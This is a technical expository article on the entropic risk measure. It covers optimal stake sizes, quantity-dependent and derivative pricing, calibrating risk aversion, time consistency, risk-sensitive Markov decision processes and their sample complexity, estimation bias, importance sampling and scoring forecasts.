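Even a person who refuses the lunch bet at full size would accept a small enough part of it. The table shows the measure for different stakes, where the person has an even chance of losing the stake or winning twice the stake. Negative values are favourable.

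| Stake | Expected loss | Entropic, γ = 0.01 | Expected shortfall, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.0 | −3.9 | 10 |
| 23.1 | −11.6 | −5.7 | 23.1 |
| 48.1 | −24.1 | 0.0 | 48.1 |
| 100 | −50.0 | 35.5 | 100 |
| 200 | −100.0 | 130.9 | 200 |

Positively homogeneous measures produce an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who minimises expected shortfall stakes nothing, while someone who minimises the expected loss stakes as much as possible.

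The entropic measure gives a best stake of 23.1 for the lunch bet. The marginal cost of a bet of x units is its expected loss per unit under the tilted model. At the best size this is zero, so the bet is fair under that model. The lunch bet is fair when losing is twice as likely as winning. Since tilting multiplies the odds of losing by exp(300γx), the best x is (log 2)/(300γ), or 0.231.

Every bet with a positive expected gain and some chance of a loss has a finite best size. As the bet grows, the measure per unit rises from the expected loss, which is negative, towards the largest possible loss, which is positive. The total therefore falls at first and eventually rises.

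For a normally distributed gain with mean m and variance σ² per unit, the measure of x units is

e_γ(xL) = −mx + (γ/2)σ²x².

Setting the derivative −m + γσ²x to zero gives

x* = m/(γσ²).

Doubling the expected gain per unit doubles the best size, doubling the standard deviation per unit divides it by four, and doubling the risk aversion halves it. At x*, the measure is −m²/(2γσ²), so the position is worth half its expected gain.

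The entropic decision-maker's best stake does not depend on wealth. With γ = 0.01, it is 23.1 on the lunch bet, whether wealth is 1,000 or 10,000. A person with logarithmic utility would stake a quarter of their wealth, which is 250 or 2,500. If ten independent lunch bets are on offer, the entropic decision-maker stakes 23.1 on each.

### Prices that depend on quantity

An indifference price leaves a person exactly as well off with a trade as without it. Barrieu and El Karoui express it as the difference between two entropic measures. If a firm already has an uncertain loss B, the least it would charge to take on a further loss L is

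e_γ(B + L) − e_γ(B).

If L is independent of B, this is e_γ(L). Otherwise the price depends on what the firm already holds.

Suppose each unit of an asset has a normally distributed payoff with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and a buyer has γ = 0.01. With nothing else at risk, the buyer would pay up to 100x − 2x² for x units, which is 98 for one unit but only 80 per unit for ten. If the buyer already had ten units, they would pay only up to 58 for an eleventh. If they had instead promised to deliver the payoff of ten units, they would pay up to 138 for one, because it would reduce their existing risk.

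If the market price is 90, the buyer should take 10/(0.01 × 400) = 2.5 units. If the seller offers only one block at that price, the buyer would accept any block of up to 5 units. Under a positively homogeneous measure, a buyer with no other risks would offer the same price per unit for every quantity.

### Hedging a derivative

*Model Risk Analysis for Entropic Hedging Strategies* (McCloud, 2026) applies this kind of pricing to derivatives that a bank cannot hedge perfectly. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on other prices. McCloud first finds the bank's best portfolio without the derivative, then the change to that portfolio that best hedges the derivative. Finally, he finds the price at which adding the hedged derivative leaves the bank no better or worse off. He solves the problem exactly for one hedging period, assuming that the hedging instruments' prices are normally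 distributed and that the derivative's payoff is a quadratic function of normal variables.

The solution divides the cost of the remaining risk into four penalties:

- **Convexity:** the derivative's value curves as market prices move, while the value of a fixed hedge follows a straight line.
- **Dimensionality:** some risks affect the derivative but none of the instruments that the bank can trade.
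- **Funding:** the asset that the bank uses to finance the position also fluctuates in value.
- **Strategy:** the bank has chosen a hedge other than the best one.

The best hedge removes only the strategy penalty. Each penalty has a matching term in the end-of-period profit or loss, so a bank can compare the risk it expected with the actual result.

By the scaling identity, the price and hedge per unit depend on γ only through its product with the number of units. In McCloud's main example, the bank hedges with a swap, a contract to exchange payments, and funds the position with a bond. If γ times the number of units is 1, his formulas give a buyer's price of 0.541 per unit and a seller's price of 0.559, compared with 0.550 for a very small trade. The buyer's discount of 0.0087 consists of 0.0023 for convexity, 0.0049 for dimensionality and 0.0015 for funding. The buyer hedges with 0.98 swaps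 per unit and the seller with 1.02, compared with 1 for a very small trade. If γ times the number of units is 10 or more, the seller cannot set any finite price, because the payoff grows with the square of a normal variable and the expected exponential is infinite.

As the bank in McCloud's model hedges more and more often, the convexity penalty disappears if market prices follow an ordinary random walk in continuous time, but the dimensionality and funding penalties remain. If price changes are correlated over time, as in fractional Brownian motion, the performance of the bank's best trading strategy per unit of time grows without bound. The model omits transaction costs, which would prevent this.

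He checked the mathematics with numerical tests and the proof language Lean, using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. He did not test the method on market data, so it is still unknown whether the penalties predict actual hedging errors. He also did not add up the penalties over the whole life of a trade.

### Choosing γ

Every price and position size above depends on γ. Decision analysts often estimate a person's risk tolerance, 1/γ, by asking for the largest amount Y for which the person would accept an even chance of winning Y or losing Y/2, as in the lunch bet. Solving for Y gives about 0.96/γ, so Y is a good estimate of 1/γ.

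In 1988 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, published rules of thumb for companies' risk tolerance, based on firms he had advised. Their tolerance was about 6.4% of annual sales, 1.24 times annual net income or 15.7% of equity. By the equity rule, a firm with equity of 100 million would have a tolerance of 15.7 million. It would value an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at 4.9996, almost the full expected gain, and would refuse any even chance of losing more than 10.9 million, whatever the possible gain. These choices avoid the absurdities in Rabin's examples.

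The three rules agree only if sales are about 2.5 times equity and net income is about 13% of equity. If the same firm had sales of 50 million and income of 5 million, its risk tolerance would be 15.7 million by the equity rule, 3.2 million by the sales rule and 6.2 million by the income rule. The rules also describe what some companies did, and those companies may not have chosen well.

If γ represents distrust of the model P, data can help to set it. Hansen and Sargent, working with Evan Anderson, proposed using the detection error probability. Suppose the data come from P or the tilted model with equal probability, and a statistician chooses the model under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that this choice is wrong. It is close to 50% if the models are almost impossible to distinguish and close to zero if the data easily separate them.

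With γ = 0.01, the loan that loses 100 with probability 1% has a tilted default probability of 2.67%. Given a hundred independent loans, the statistician chooses the tilted model if at least two default. The chance of a mistake is 26% if P is true and 25% if the tilted model is true, so the detection error probability is about 26%. With a thousand loans, it falls to about 2%, which would give a lender good reason to lower γ.

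For n independent observations of a normal loss with standard deviation σ, the detection error probability is Φ(−γσ√n/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 20 and the supervisor wants a probability of 10%, γ should be 0.0128 with a hundred observations and 0.0064 with four hundred.

If the supervisor applies this method separately to every position, positive homogeneity returns. For ten loans to one borrower, γ = 0.01 gives a tilted default probability of 99.6%, which even a few records would rule out. To keep the detection error probability at its value for one loan, the supervisor must reduce γ to 0.001, and the requirement is then exactly ten times that for one loan. To keep the extra charge for size, the supervisor must choose γ once, for a reference position, and apply it to all the others.

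### Firms of different sizes

Howard's rules instead vary γ with the size of the firm, as a supervisor would by setting each firm's risk tolerance at a fixed share of its capital. If one firm is k times as large as another in every respect, its best position sizes are also k times as large. This restores homogeneity across firms, but not within each firm, where γ is still fixed.

Under the equity rule, however, choices depend on wealth. A firm accepts the lunch bet only if its equity is above 1,324. With equity of 1,000, its tolerance is 157 and the bet's measure is 12.8. If the firm receives a further 1,000 and immediately updates its tolerance to 314, the bet's measure falls to −15.5. The sure gain of 1,000 therefore improves the firm's position by 1,028, so cash additivity fails.

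A firm that always updates γ in this way treats small bets as if it had a constant relative risk aversion (absolute risk aversion times wealth) of 1/0.157, or about 6.4.

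## What happens when decisions are made over several periods?

After making a loan, a lender learns more about the borrower and can then hold the loan, sell it or insure it. The entropic measure suits such sequences of decisions because its requirement today is always consistent with its later requirements. Expected shortfall lacks this property. However, because the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, discounting a distant loss also lowers the risk aversion that applies to it.

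### Today's requirement and tomorrow's

Let E_t be the expected value given everything the lender knows by time t. The conditional entropic measure is

e_{γ,t}(L) = (1/γ) log E_t[exp(γL)].

Seen from today, this amount is uncertain, because it depends on the news. Applying the measure to it gives back today's requirement:

e_γ(e_{γ,t}(L)) = e_γ(L).

The proof uses the tower property of conditional expectations. Since exp(γe_{γ,t}(L)) = E_t[exp(γL)], its expected value is E[exp(γL)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives the recursion.

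Suppose the loan that loses 100 with probability 1% comes up for review halfway through the year. With probability 10%, the borrower suffers a downgrade and then defaults with probability 10%. Otherwise the borrower is certain to repay. With γ = 0.01, the requirement after a downgrade is 100 log(0.9 + 0.1e), or 15.86, and without one it is zero. Today's requirement is

100 log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(0.1586)) = 1.70,

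the same as without the review. The expected value of the later requirement is only 1.59. The rest is a charge for not knowing whether the downgrade will happen.

The dual form also splits by stage. The tilted model raises the probability of a downgrade from 10% to 11.5%, and the probability of default after a downgrade from 10% to 23.2%. Their product is the same 2.67% as before. The relative entropy penalty of 0.97 consists of 0.12 for the downgrade and 0.85 for what follows it.

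### Rankings that reverse

Now suppose the lender can agree in advance to pay a fixed price to pass on the loan if the downgrade happens. The table shows the highest price worth agreeing to today and the highest price worth paying after the downgrade.

| Risk measure | Highest price today | Highest price after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
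| Value at risk, 5% | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, 5% | 20 | 100 |
| Entropic value at risk, 5% | 76.8 | 100 |

At a price of 50, a lender who uses expected shortfall plans to keep the loan, because keeping it has a risk of 20 today and agreeing to sell it after a downgrade has a risk of 50. After a downgrade, keeping the loan has a risk of 100, so the lender sells. The lender could foresee this change of mind, because the two plans differ only after a downgrade, when selling is certain to look better.

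The reversal occurs because the worst 5% of cases today consist of defaults (1%) and cases with no loss (4%). After a downgrade, the probability of default is 10%, so the worst 5% of the remaining cases are all defaults.

A time-consistent measure rules out such reversals, because a ranking certain to hold tomorrow must already hold today. The recursion makes the entropic measure time-consistent. If e_{γ,t}(L) is at most e_{γ,t}(M) whatever the news, then applying e_γ to both sides preserves the inequality, since e_γ is monotone, and the recursion then gives that e_γ(L) is at most e_γ(M). *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) calls this strong time consistency and traces its link to Richard Bellman's principle that the remainder of a best plan must itself be a best plan. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts the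 entropic measure for its time consistency, so that a decision to accept a risk is stable when the same rule is applied again later.

Applying expected shortfall to its own later values makes it consistent over time, but the result depends on how often this is done. For the loan, a single review raises the requirement from 20 to 100. For a normal loss with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 that builds up evenly over a year, expected shortfall at the 5% level is 41.3 with one evaluation, 142.9 with monthly evaluations and 652 with daily ones. The entropic requirement with γ = 0.01 is 2.0 in every case. *Financial Resilience Evaluation* notes that expected shortfall over a short period shrinks only with the square root of the period's length, so the charge per unit of time grows without limit as periods get shorter. The entropic charge for volatility shrinks in proportion to the length,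 so the total stays the same however the year is divided.

Time consistency also requires γ to stay the same. Suppose a lender earns a fee of 2 on a loan, and a supervisor plans to lower γ from 0.05 to 0.01 next month, when more data on defaults will be available. Before the fee, the loan's requirement is 18.12 today, so the loan is unacceptable. If no news about the borrower arrives before next month, the requirement will fall to 1.70, which is less than the fee, so the loan is certain to be acceptable then.

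*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies the entropic measure with changing risk aversion alongside weaker forms of consistency. Two of these follow from the recursion because the requirement rises with γ. A position certain to be acceptable tomorrow is acceptable today if γ never falls, and one certain to be unacceptable tomorrow is unacceptable today if γ never rises.

### Planning backwards without discounting

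A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. In each period, the decision-maker observes the state of a system, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state and period.

Let c(s,a) be the cost of action a in state s, and let V_t(s) be the lowest entropic requirement that any policy can achieve for the costs from period t onwards. If there is no discounting, then

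V_t(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + e_γ(V_{t+1}(s′)) },

where s′ is the random next state. This is a Bellman equation, and solving it backwards from the last period is called dynamic programming. Cash additivity takes the current cost outside the measure. The recursion allows V_{t+1} to stand in for all later costs, and monotonicity ensures that reducing the requirement in a later state never increases today's.

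With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 periods, there are 2²⁰⁰ policies that choose an action for each state and period. Solving the Bellman equation finds the best of them with 400 one-step calculations.

For example, suppose the lender can pay 12 to transfer the loan after a downgrade. Working backwards, the lender first compares 12 with 15.86 and decides to transfer it. Today's requirement is then 100 log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(0.12)) = 1.27 instead of 1.70, so the option to transfer the loan is worth 0.44.

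The lender does not need to remember past losses, because these losses multiply the expected exponential of every option by the same factor, just as existing wealth does. With expected shortfall, the best action can depend on how much the lender has already lost. In *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) note that dynamic programming for expected shortfall therefore needs an extra continuous state variable, which makes the calculation much harder.

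Ronald Howard and James Matheson began this line of work in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) surveys later work, including problems where the decision-maker only partly observes the state. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) emphasises that a policy that is optimal for the whole problem under an entropic risk measure is also optimal for every later subproblem, which is generally not true of other risk measures.

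If the process has no fixed end, the same γ applies in every period, so the best action need not depend on the date. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) shows that stationary policies, which ignore the date, are optimal for undiscounted total reward under both the entropic measure and entropic value at risk.

However, the total requirement can be infinite. Suppose a faulty machine costs 5 per period and has a 5% chance of being replaced at the end of each period. The expected total cost is 100, and the entropic requirement with γ = 0.01 is 370.5. If the machine costs 10 per period, the expected total is 200 but the requirement is infinite. Each additional period multiplies the probability that the machine lasts that long by 0.95 and the exponential weight by 1.105, so their product grows without limit.

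### Discounting lowers risk aversion

Suppose a cost of 1 next period counts as δ today, where δ is below 1. To write a Bellman equation, we need to take δ outside the measure. Under a positively homogeneous measure this would be simple. For the entropic measure, the scaling identity gives

e_γ(δL) = δe_{δγ}(L).

The discount factor can be moved outside the risk measure, but the risk aversion inside then falls from γ to δγ. Repeating this step over t periods gives an effective risk aversion of γδᵗ. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.01. Its last column gives the requirement for the loan, measured in the money of the period in which the loss occurs.

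| Period | Discount factor | Effective risk aversion | Requirement for one loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.0100 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.0060 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.0036 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.0008 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

A loss of 100 in period 20 has a present value of 35.8, so its risk charge per unit is the same as for a smaller position.

The best policy therefore depends on the date, even if nothing else changes over time. Suppose a lender makes a new loan to an independent borrower every period and can insure each loan for 1.40. Without discounting, the requirement for an uninsured loan is 1.70, so the lender would always insure. With δ = 0.95, the requirement falls to 1.41 in period 8 and 1.39 in period 9, so the lender plans to insure the first nine loans (periods 0 to 8) and none after that.

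This plan is consistent only if the lender keeps counting from the original date. If γ is fixed per unit of today's money, risk aversion per unit of later money must fall, as it would after a change of currency. A lender who reconsidered in period 9 and reset γ to 0.01 would buy the insurance after all.

### Computing the best discounted policy

Hau and colleagues turned the falling risk aversion into an algorithm. In terms of costs, their Bellman equation is

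V_t(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + δe_{γδ^(t+1)}(V_{t+1}(s′)) },

where V_t now measures the remaining costs in period-t money, with risk aversion γδᵗ. A best policy exists that uses only the current state and the date, with no need to randomise.

An infinite horizon is harder because there is no last period to work backwards from and the policy keeps changing. Since risk aversion approaches zero over time, the algorithm can choose a period T, find the policy with the lowest expected cost for all later periods, then work backwards from T with the risk-sensitive equation.

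The error from ignoring risk after period T is at most γδ^(2T)Δ²/8, where Δ is the range of the total discounted cost. This bound uses Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that the entropic requirement of a loss with range Δ exceeds its expected value by at most γΔ²/8. One factor of δᵀ comes from the lower risk aversion at T and the other from discounting the error back to today.

With γ = 0.01, δ = 0.95 and costs between 0 and 100 in each period, Δ is 2,000, and planning 84 periods ahead keeps the error below 1. If the lender instead followed an arbitrary policy after T, the error would fall only at the rate δᵀ, so making it very small would take about twice as many periods.

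The same method can minimise entropic value at risk, even though that measure has no recursion of its own. Entropic value at risk is the lowest value of c/γ + e_γ(L) over all γ, so one can find the best entropic policy for each of many values of γ and choose the policy with the lowest sum. Hau and colleagues typically needed 20 to 50 values. The best γ depends on the whole problem as seen from today, so a decision-maker who repeated the calculation later might choose a different γ and abandon the plan.

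They tested this version on five standard problems over 100 periods, simulating each policy 100,000 times. The problems involve rewards rather than costs. The table shows the sure reward equivalent to each policy under entropic value at risk at the 10% level, so higher is better.

| Policy | Machine replacement | Gambler's ruin | Inventory 1 | Inventory 2 | River swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | −6.73 | 5.34 | 67.4 | 189 | 303 |
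| Risk aversion not reduced over time | −10.00 | 4.17 | 64.6 | 188 | 217 |
| Highest expected reward | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |

Failing to reduce risk aversion over time made the result worse on every problem, and much worse on two of them. The policy with the highest expected reward did slightly better than the full algorithm at machine replacement, which can happen because the algorithm only guarantees a policy within a chosen error of the best. The algorithm took between 1 and 7 seconds per problem, while a method for expected shortfall with the additional state variable took between 15 seconds and 13 minutes.

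A fixed risk measure would be simpler, but it would have to satisfy both the recursion and positive homogeneity. Of the common law-invariant measures that Hau and colleagues compare, only the expected value and the worst case satisfy both.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a different problem in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. Their decision-maker is unsure of the transition probabilities and applies a risk measure to the resulting expected return. Under mild conditions, the only law-invariant measures for which discounted dynamic programming works are the average, the worst case and the best case, so the entropic measure with a fixed γ is ruled out here too.

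### Applying the measure afresh in each period

Another approach is to build the Bellman equation into the objective. The recursive entropic objective evaluates the next period's value with the same γ every time:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + δe_γ(V(s′)) }.

Because γ no longer falls, the equation does not depend on the date, and a stationary policy is optimal. The lender who can insure each loan for 1.40 now insures every loan.

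The static objective, which is the entropic measure of the total discounted loss, can rank policies differently from the recursive objective. If the lender never insures, the expected discounted loss over an infinite future is 20, the static objective is 26.5 and the recursive objective is 34.1. If the lender always insures, both objectives are 28.0. Never insuring is therefore the better of these two policies under the static objective but the worse under the recursive one. The best plan under the static objective is to insure only the first nine loans, which gives a value of 25.3.

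The recursive objective no longer depends only on the distribution of total discounted cost. Suppose the loan's possible loss of 100 falls due two periods from now. The static requirement is 1.46, regardless of when the lender learns about the default. The recursive requirement is 1.54 if the lender learns only when the loss falls due and 1.49 if the lender learns one period earlier. Learning earlier lowers the requirement because the lender then discounts the loss once before applying the measure.

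Hau and colleagues consider this dependence on timing a serious drawback, because it makes the result hard to interpret and can even lead to a preference for more variable returns. In their experiments with γ = 0.5, the recursive policy did worse than the static one on four of the five problems and tied on the fifth. But they judged both policies by the entropic value at risk of the total reward, which the recursive policy is not designed to improve.

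Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, defend the recursive objective because a policy with an acceptable total risk may still pass through very dangerous states, which the recursive objective discourages at every step. They accept that this may be too cautious for some applications and treat the static and recursive objectives as different modelling choices. If the concern is the total loss by some final date, the static objective matches it directly. The recursive objective makes more sense for someone who must justify the risk again in every period by the same standard.

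The recursive objective still lacks positive homogeneity, so a stationary policy that suits a small lender may not suit a large one.

### Learning a policy from data

So far, the decision-maker has known the transition probabilities. Mortensen and Talebi asked how much data is needed when these probabilities are unknown but a simulator can generate the next state for any state and action. Their method draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the probabilities from the observed frequencies and solves the recursive Bellman equation as if the estimates were exact.

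Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted error. Let H = 1/(1 − δ) be the effective horizon, which is 20 periods when δ = 0.95. Costs in each period lie between 0 and 1, so γ is measured per unit of the largest possible cost in one period. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Mortensen and Talebi showed that their method estimates the best values with high probability from

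SA · H² exp(2γH)/(γ²ε²)

samples, and that on the hardest problems every method needs at least

SA · exp(γH)/(γ²ε²).

In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same method needs only

SA · H² exp(γH)/(γ²ε²).

The exponential factors in the upper and lower bounds now match, leaving a gap of H². Finding a good policy, rather than estimating its value, multiplies the upper bound by at most the smaller of S and H².

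The improvement is very large when risk aversion is high. If costs range from 0 to 100, γ = 0.01 and H = 20, then γ is 1 in the rescaled units and γH is 20. The exponential factor falls from exp(40), about 2 × 10¹⁷, to exp(20), about 490 million. Without risk aversion, the best possible bound grows like H³, which is 8,000 in this example.

The exponential growth arises because the worst possible future has an exponential weight up to exp(γH) times that of the best. An outcome with a probability of exp(−γH) can therefore change the average weight substantially, but it takes about exp(γH) samples to see it once. Since γH is risk aversion multiplied by the largest possible discounted cost, doubling every cost squares exp(γH), an effect that positive homogeneity would rule out.

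The earlier analysis allowed for the largest possible spread of weights and the smallest possible average at the same time. Bahrami and colleagues observed that these cannot occur together, because a small average requires large weights to be rare, which limits the variance of the weights. Taking this into account halves the exponent.

Discounting makes the proof harder. In an undiscounted problem, exp(γV) depends linearly on the transition probabilities. With discounting, the Bellman equation for a given action becomes

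exp(γV(s)) = exp(γc(s,a)) · (E[exp(γV(s′))])^δ,

and the power δ destroys the linearity.

Often the learner has no simulator and must rely on a record of past decisions. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi study this offline setting in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026). Their algorithm penalizes each action more heavily the less often it appears in the data, so it avoids actions that look good only because of a few lucky observations.

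The amount of data required depends on how well the record covers the best policy. A coefficient C measures this, and is high if the past decision-maker rarely took the actions that the best policy takes. When ε is small, the algorithm succeeds with about

SC · H² exp(γH)/(dγ²ε²)

observations, where d is the share of time, with later periods discounted, that the best policy spends in its least-visited state. On the hardest problems, every method needs at least

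SC · H exp(γH)/(γ²ε²).

The exponential factor is again unavoidable, but there is a gap of H/d between the upper and lower bounds. If the best policy never visits some state, d is zero and the upper bound gives no guarantee. As γ approaches zero, the exact form of the lower bound approaches the known risk-neutral bound, which grows with H³.

All these lower bounds are for the hardest problems, so a particular problem may need far less data. They also apply to the recursive objective, whose risk aversion stays the same in every period.

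### Several decision-makers

In a game, each player's best policy depends on the others'. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, study games in which players move a token around a graph, chance decides some of the moves, and each player's reward depends on where the token stops. Each player has their own γ, which may be negative for someone who likes risk. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by their own entropic measure by changing only their own strategy.

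Brice and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if no reward is negative. But no algorithm can decide in general whether some equilibrium gives each player a value within a specified range. The problem becomes decidable if every player is extremely cautious or extremely optimistic, and so considers only the worst or the best outcome that has a positive probability.

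## Can the entropic requirement be estimated and tested on data?

Rare, large losses carry most of the exponential weight, which is why learning a cautious policy can take so many samples. Estimating the requirement for a single position runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a lender has records of n independent losses L₁, …, L_n, all with the distribution of L. The plug-in estimator replaces the expected value in the formula with the sample average:

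ê = (1/γ) log[(exp(γL₁) + … + exp(γL_n))/n].

For the loan that loses 100 with probability 1%, and with γ = 0.01, the estimated requirement from records of 100 such loans depends only on the number of defaults. There is a 37% chance of no defaults, in which case the estimate is zero. With one default the estimate is 1.70, which is correct, and with two it is 3.38.

The estimate is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of the sample average is at most the logarithm of its expected value, which gives the true requirement. The two are equal only if the loss is certain.

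### The size of the error

Let m be the true average weight E[exp(γL)] and Ȳ the sample average. For Ȳ close to m,

log Ȳ ≈ log m + (Ȳ − m)/m − (Ȳ − m)²/(2m²).

The middle term is zero on average, and the expected value of (Ȳ − m)² is the variance of exp(γL) divided by n. Writing v for Var(exp(γL))/m², we get

bias ≈ −v/(2γn) and variance ≈ v/(γ²n).

For one loan, v is 0.028. With a hundred observations, the bias is only −0.014, but the standard deviation is 1.68, about as large as the requirement. The lender would need ten thousand observations to reduce the standard deviation to 0.17.

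The number v has a direct connection with the lack of positive homogeneity. Since E[exp(2γL)] = exp(γe_γ(2L)),

v = exp(γ[e_γ(2L) − 2e_γ(L)]) − 1.

The expression in square brackets is the extra charge for doubling the position. The more steeply the requirement rises with size, the harder it is to estimate. Both approximations also hold only if E[exp(2γL)] is finite, which is a stronger condition than the requirement being finite. For the gamma-distributed insurance loss discussed earlier, v is finite only for γ below 2.08, half the limit for the requirement itself.

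Sadana and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes and found that insurers with high risk aversion underestimate the premium considerably, even with 500 observations. This happens because v, by its formula, rises from 1.9 at γ = 1 to about 200 million at γ = 2.

### Why large positions are harder

The table shows the average estimate from a hundred observations for several loans to the same borrower.

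| Loans to one borrower | True requirement | Average estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1% |
| 2 | 6.19 | 6.02 | 3% |
| 5 | 90.6 | 72.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 539.9 | 364.4 | 33% |

For ten loans, v is 98, and a hundred observations are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The approximation gives a bias of −49, but the actual bias is −176. As the position grows, the underestimate approaches 37% of the requirement, because 37% is the chance that the records contain no default.

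In a large position, the largest observation determines almost everything. If L_max is the largest loss per unit in the records, the sample average for λ units is at least exp(γλL_max)/n and at most exp(γλL_max), so

λL_max − (log n)/γ ≤ ê ≤ λL_max.

As the position grows, the estimate per unit approaches the largest loss seen so far, while the true requirement per unit approaches the largest possible loss. If each unit has a normal loss with mean zero and standard deviation 20, the largest of a thousand observations is typically about 65, so the estimate for a hundred units can't exceed about 6,500. The true requirement is 20,000. A positively homogeneous measure avoids this problem because the estimate for a hundred units is exactly a hundred times the estimate for one, with the same relative error.

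### Correcting the bias

One correction is to estimate v from the data and add v/(2γn). Another is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the records and measures how far their estimates fall below the original estimate on average. Neither can correct for a loss that is missing from the records. If none of a hundred loans has defaulted, the estimate of v is zero and every new sample consists of zeros, so both corrections are zero.

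Sadana and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the records first. They draw many samples from the fitted distribution, whose entropic requirement is known, and add the median underestimate to the original estimate. An ordinary maximum likelihood fit still gives too small a correction, because it mostly matches the middle of the data. They propose two other fits, both using mixtures of normal distributions:

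- One splits the records into groups, estimates the requirement in each group, and chooses the mixture that best reproduces the spread of these estimates.
- The other also splits the records into groups, but matches the distribution of the largest loss in each group.

They tested the corrections on three projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random amount, with γ = 3 and 1,000 data sets of 10,000 observations each. Most existing methods underestimated the risk of the two larger projects so badly that they ranked the largest best. Either correction ranked the smallest best. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each observation against an estimate from all the others, gave risk estimates that were too high on average but too low in more than 75% of the data sets.

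A second experiment had an insurer with γ = 2 and five households with correlated gamma losses. The insurer planned for the worst case in which every recorded scenario could shift by up to a fixed distance, which it had to choose from the data. Ordinary cross-validation chose too small a distance, which made premiums too low, while the corrected versions came close to a choice made with a million test scenarios. Premiums per unit of cover rose with the amount of data, which Sadana and colleagues attribute to better estimates of risk. But the losses in the main test had scale 0.45, so the requirement is finite only for γ below 2.22. Four of the five households had a higher γ than that, so their estimated willingness to pay had no finite value to converge to.

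A lender with a hundred loans and no defaults needs outside information or a deliberately cautious estimate of the default probability. The highest default probability that a test on the lender's records would not reject at the 5% level is 2.95%. This gives a requirement of 4.95 for one loan and 648 for ten loans to one borrower.

### Simulating under the tilted model

Sometimes a bank has a complete model P of its portfolio but can't calculate E[exp(γL)] exactly, so it has to simulate. Plain simulation has the same errors as historical data. Importance sampling reduces them by simulating under another model Q, in which large losses are more common, and correcting the weights:

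E[exp(γL)] = E_Q[exp(γL) · dP/dQ].

If Q is the tilted model, the amount inside the expectation is m in every scenario, so a single draw gives the exact answer. The bank can't use this model directly because its density contains the unknown m, but an approximation is often enough. For ten loans to one borrower, simulating defaults with probability 50% instead of 1% lowers v from 98 to 0.98, so the bank needs a hundredth as many draws. For 25 units of the normal loss above, v is about 7 × 10¹⁰ under plain simulation. The tilted model is centred five standard deviations above the mean, but shifting the mean by only four lowers v to 1.7.

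*Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) gives a similar example, in which tilting turns an exponentially large variance into a bounded one. Tilting is worthwhile only if the bank can simulate the tilted model with about as much computation as P, as *A framework for adaptive Monte-Carlo procedures* (2010) points out. It also can't improve estimates from historical data, because past losses came from the true distribution and can't be redrawn from another.

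### Scoring competing forecasts

Suppose two risk managers forecast the requirement for the same series of loans. To decide whose forecasts are better, a bank can score each forecast x with a function S(x, L) once the loss L is known, where lower is better. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, defines a property of a distribution as elicitable if, for some scoring function, the true value is the only forecast with the lowest expected score. A forecaster who wants a low score then has a reason to report what they believe.

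The mean is elicitable, for example with squared error. The entropic measure is an increasing function of the mean of exp(γL), so it is elicitable too. One suitable score is the total cost from the optimized certainty equivalent:

S(x, L) = x + (exp(γ(L − x)) − 1)/γ.

The expected score is lowest at x = e_γ(L), as derived earlier. A forecast that is too low by d raises the expected score above this minimum by (exp(γd) − 1 − γd)/γ, a larger penalty than for a forecast that is too high by the same amount.

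Other scores have the same minimiser. Brehmer shows that for any strictly convex function f, the score −f(u) − f′(u)(y − u) elicits the mean of y. Taking y = exp(γL), u = exp(γx) and f(u) = −log u gives γ times the score above, while f(u) = u² is equivalent to squared error between the exponentials. These two scores can rank wrong forecasts differently. For ten loans to one borrower, where the true requirement is 539.9, the first score ranks a forecast of 600 above one of 450 and squared error reverses the order, so a supervisor who worries about underestimates should prefer the first score.

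Expected shortfall is not elicitable. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, the same forecast minimises the expected score under both, and therefore under any mixture of them, so the mixture must have that value too. At the 5% level, the loan and a sure loss of 20 both have an expected shortfall of 20, but an equal mixture of the two has an expected shortfall of 28. The entropic measure satisfies this condition, which is another form of de Finetti's associativity condition. For example, the loan and a sure loss of 1.70 both have a requirement of 1.70, and so does an equal mixture of them.

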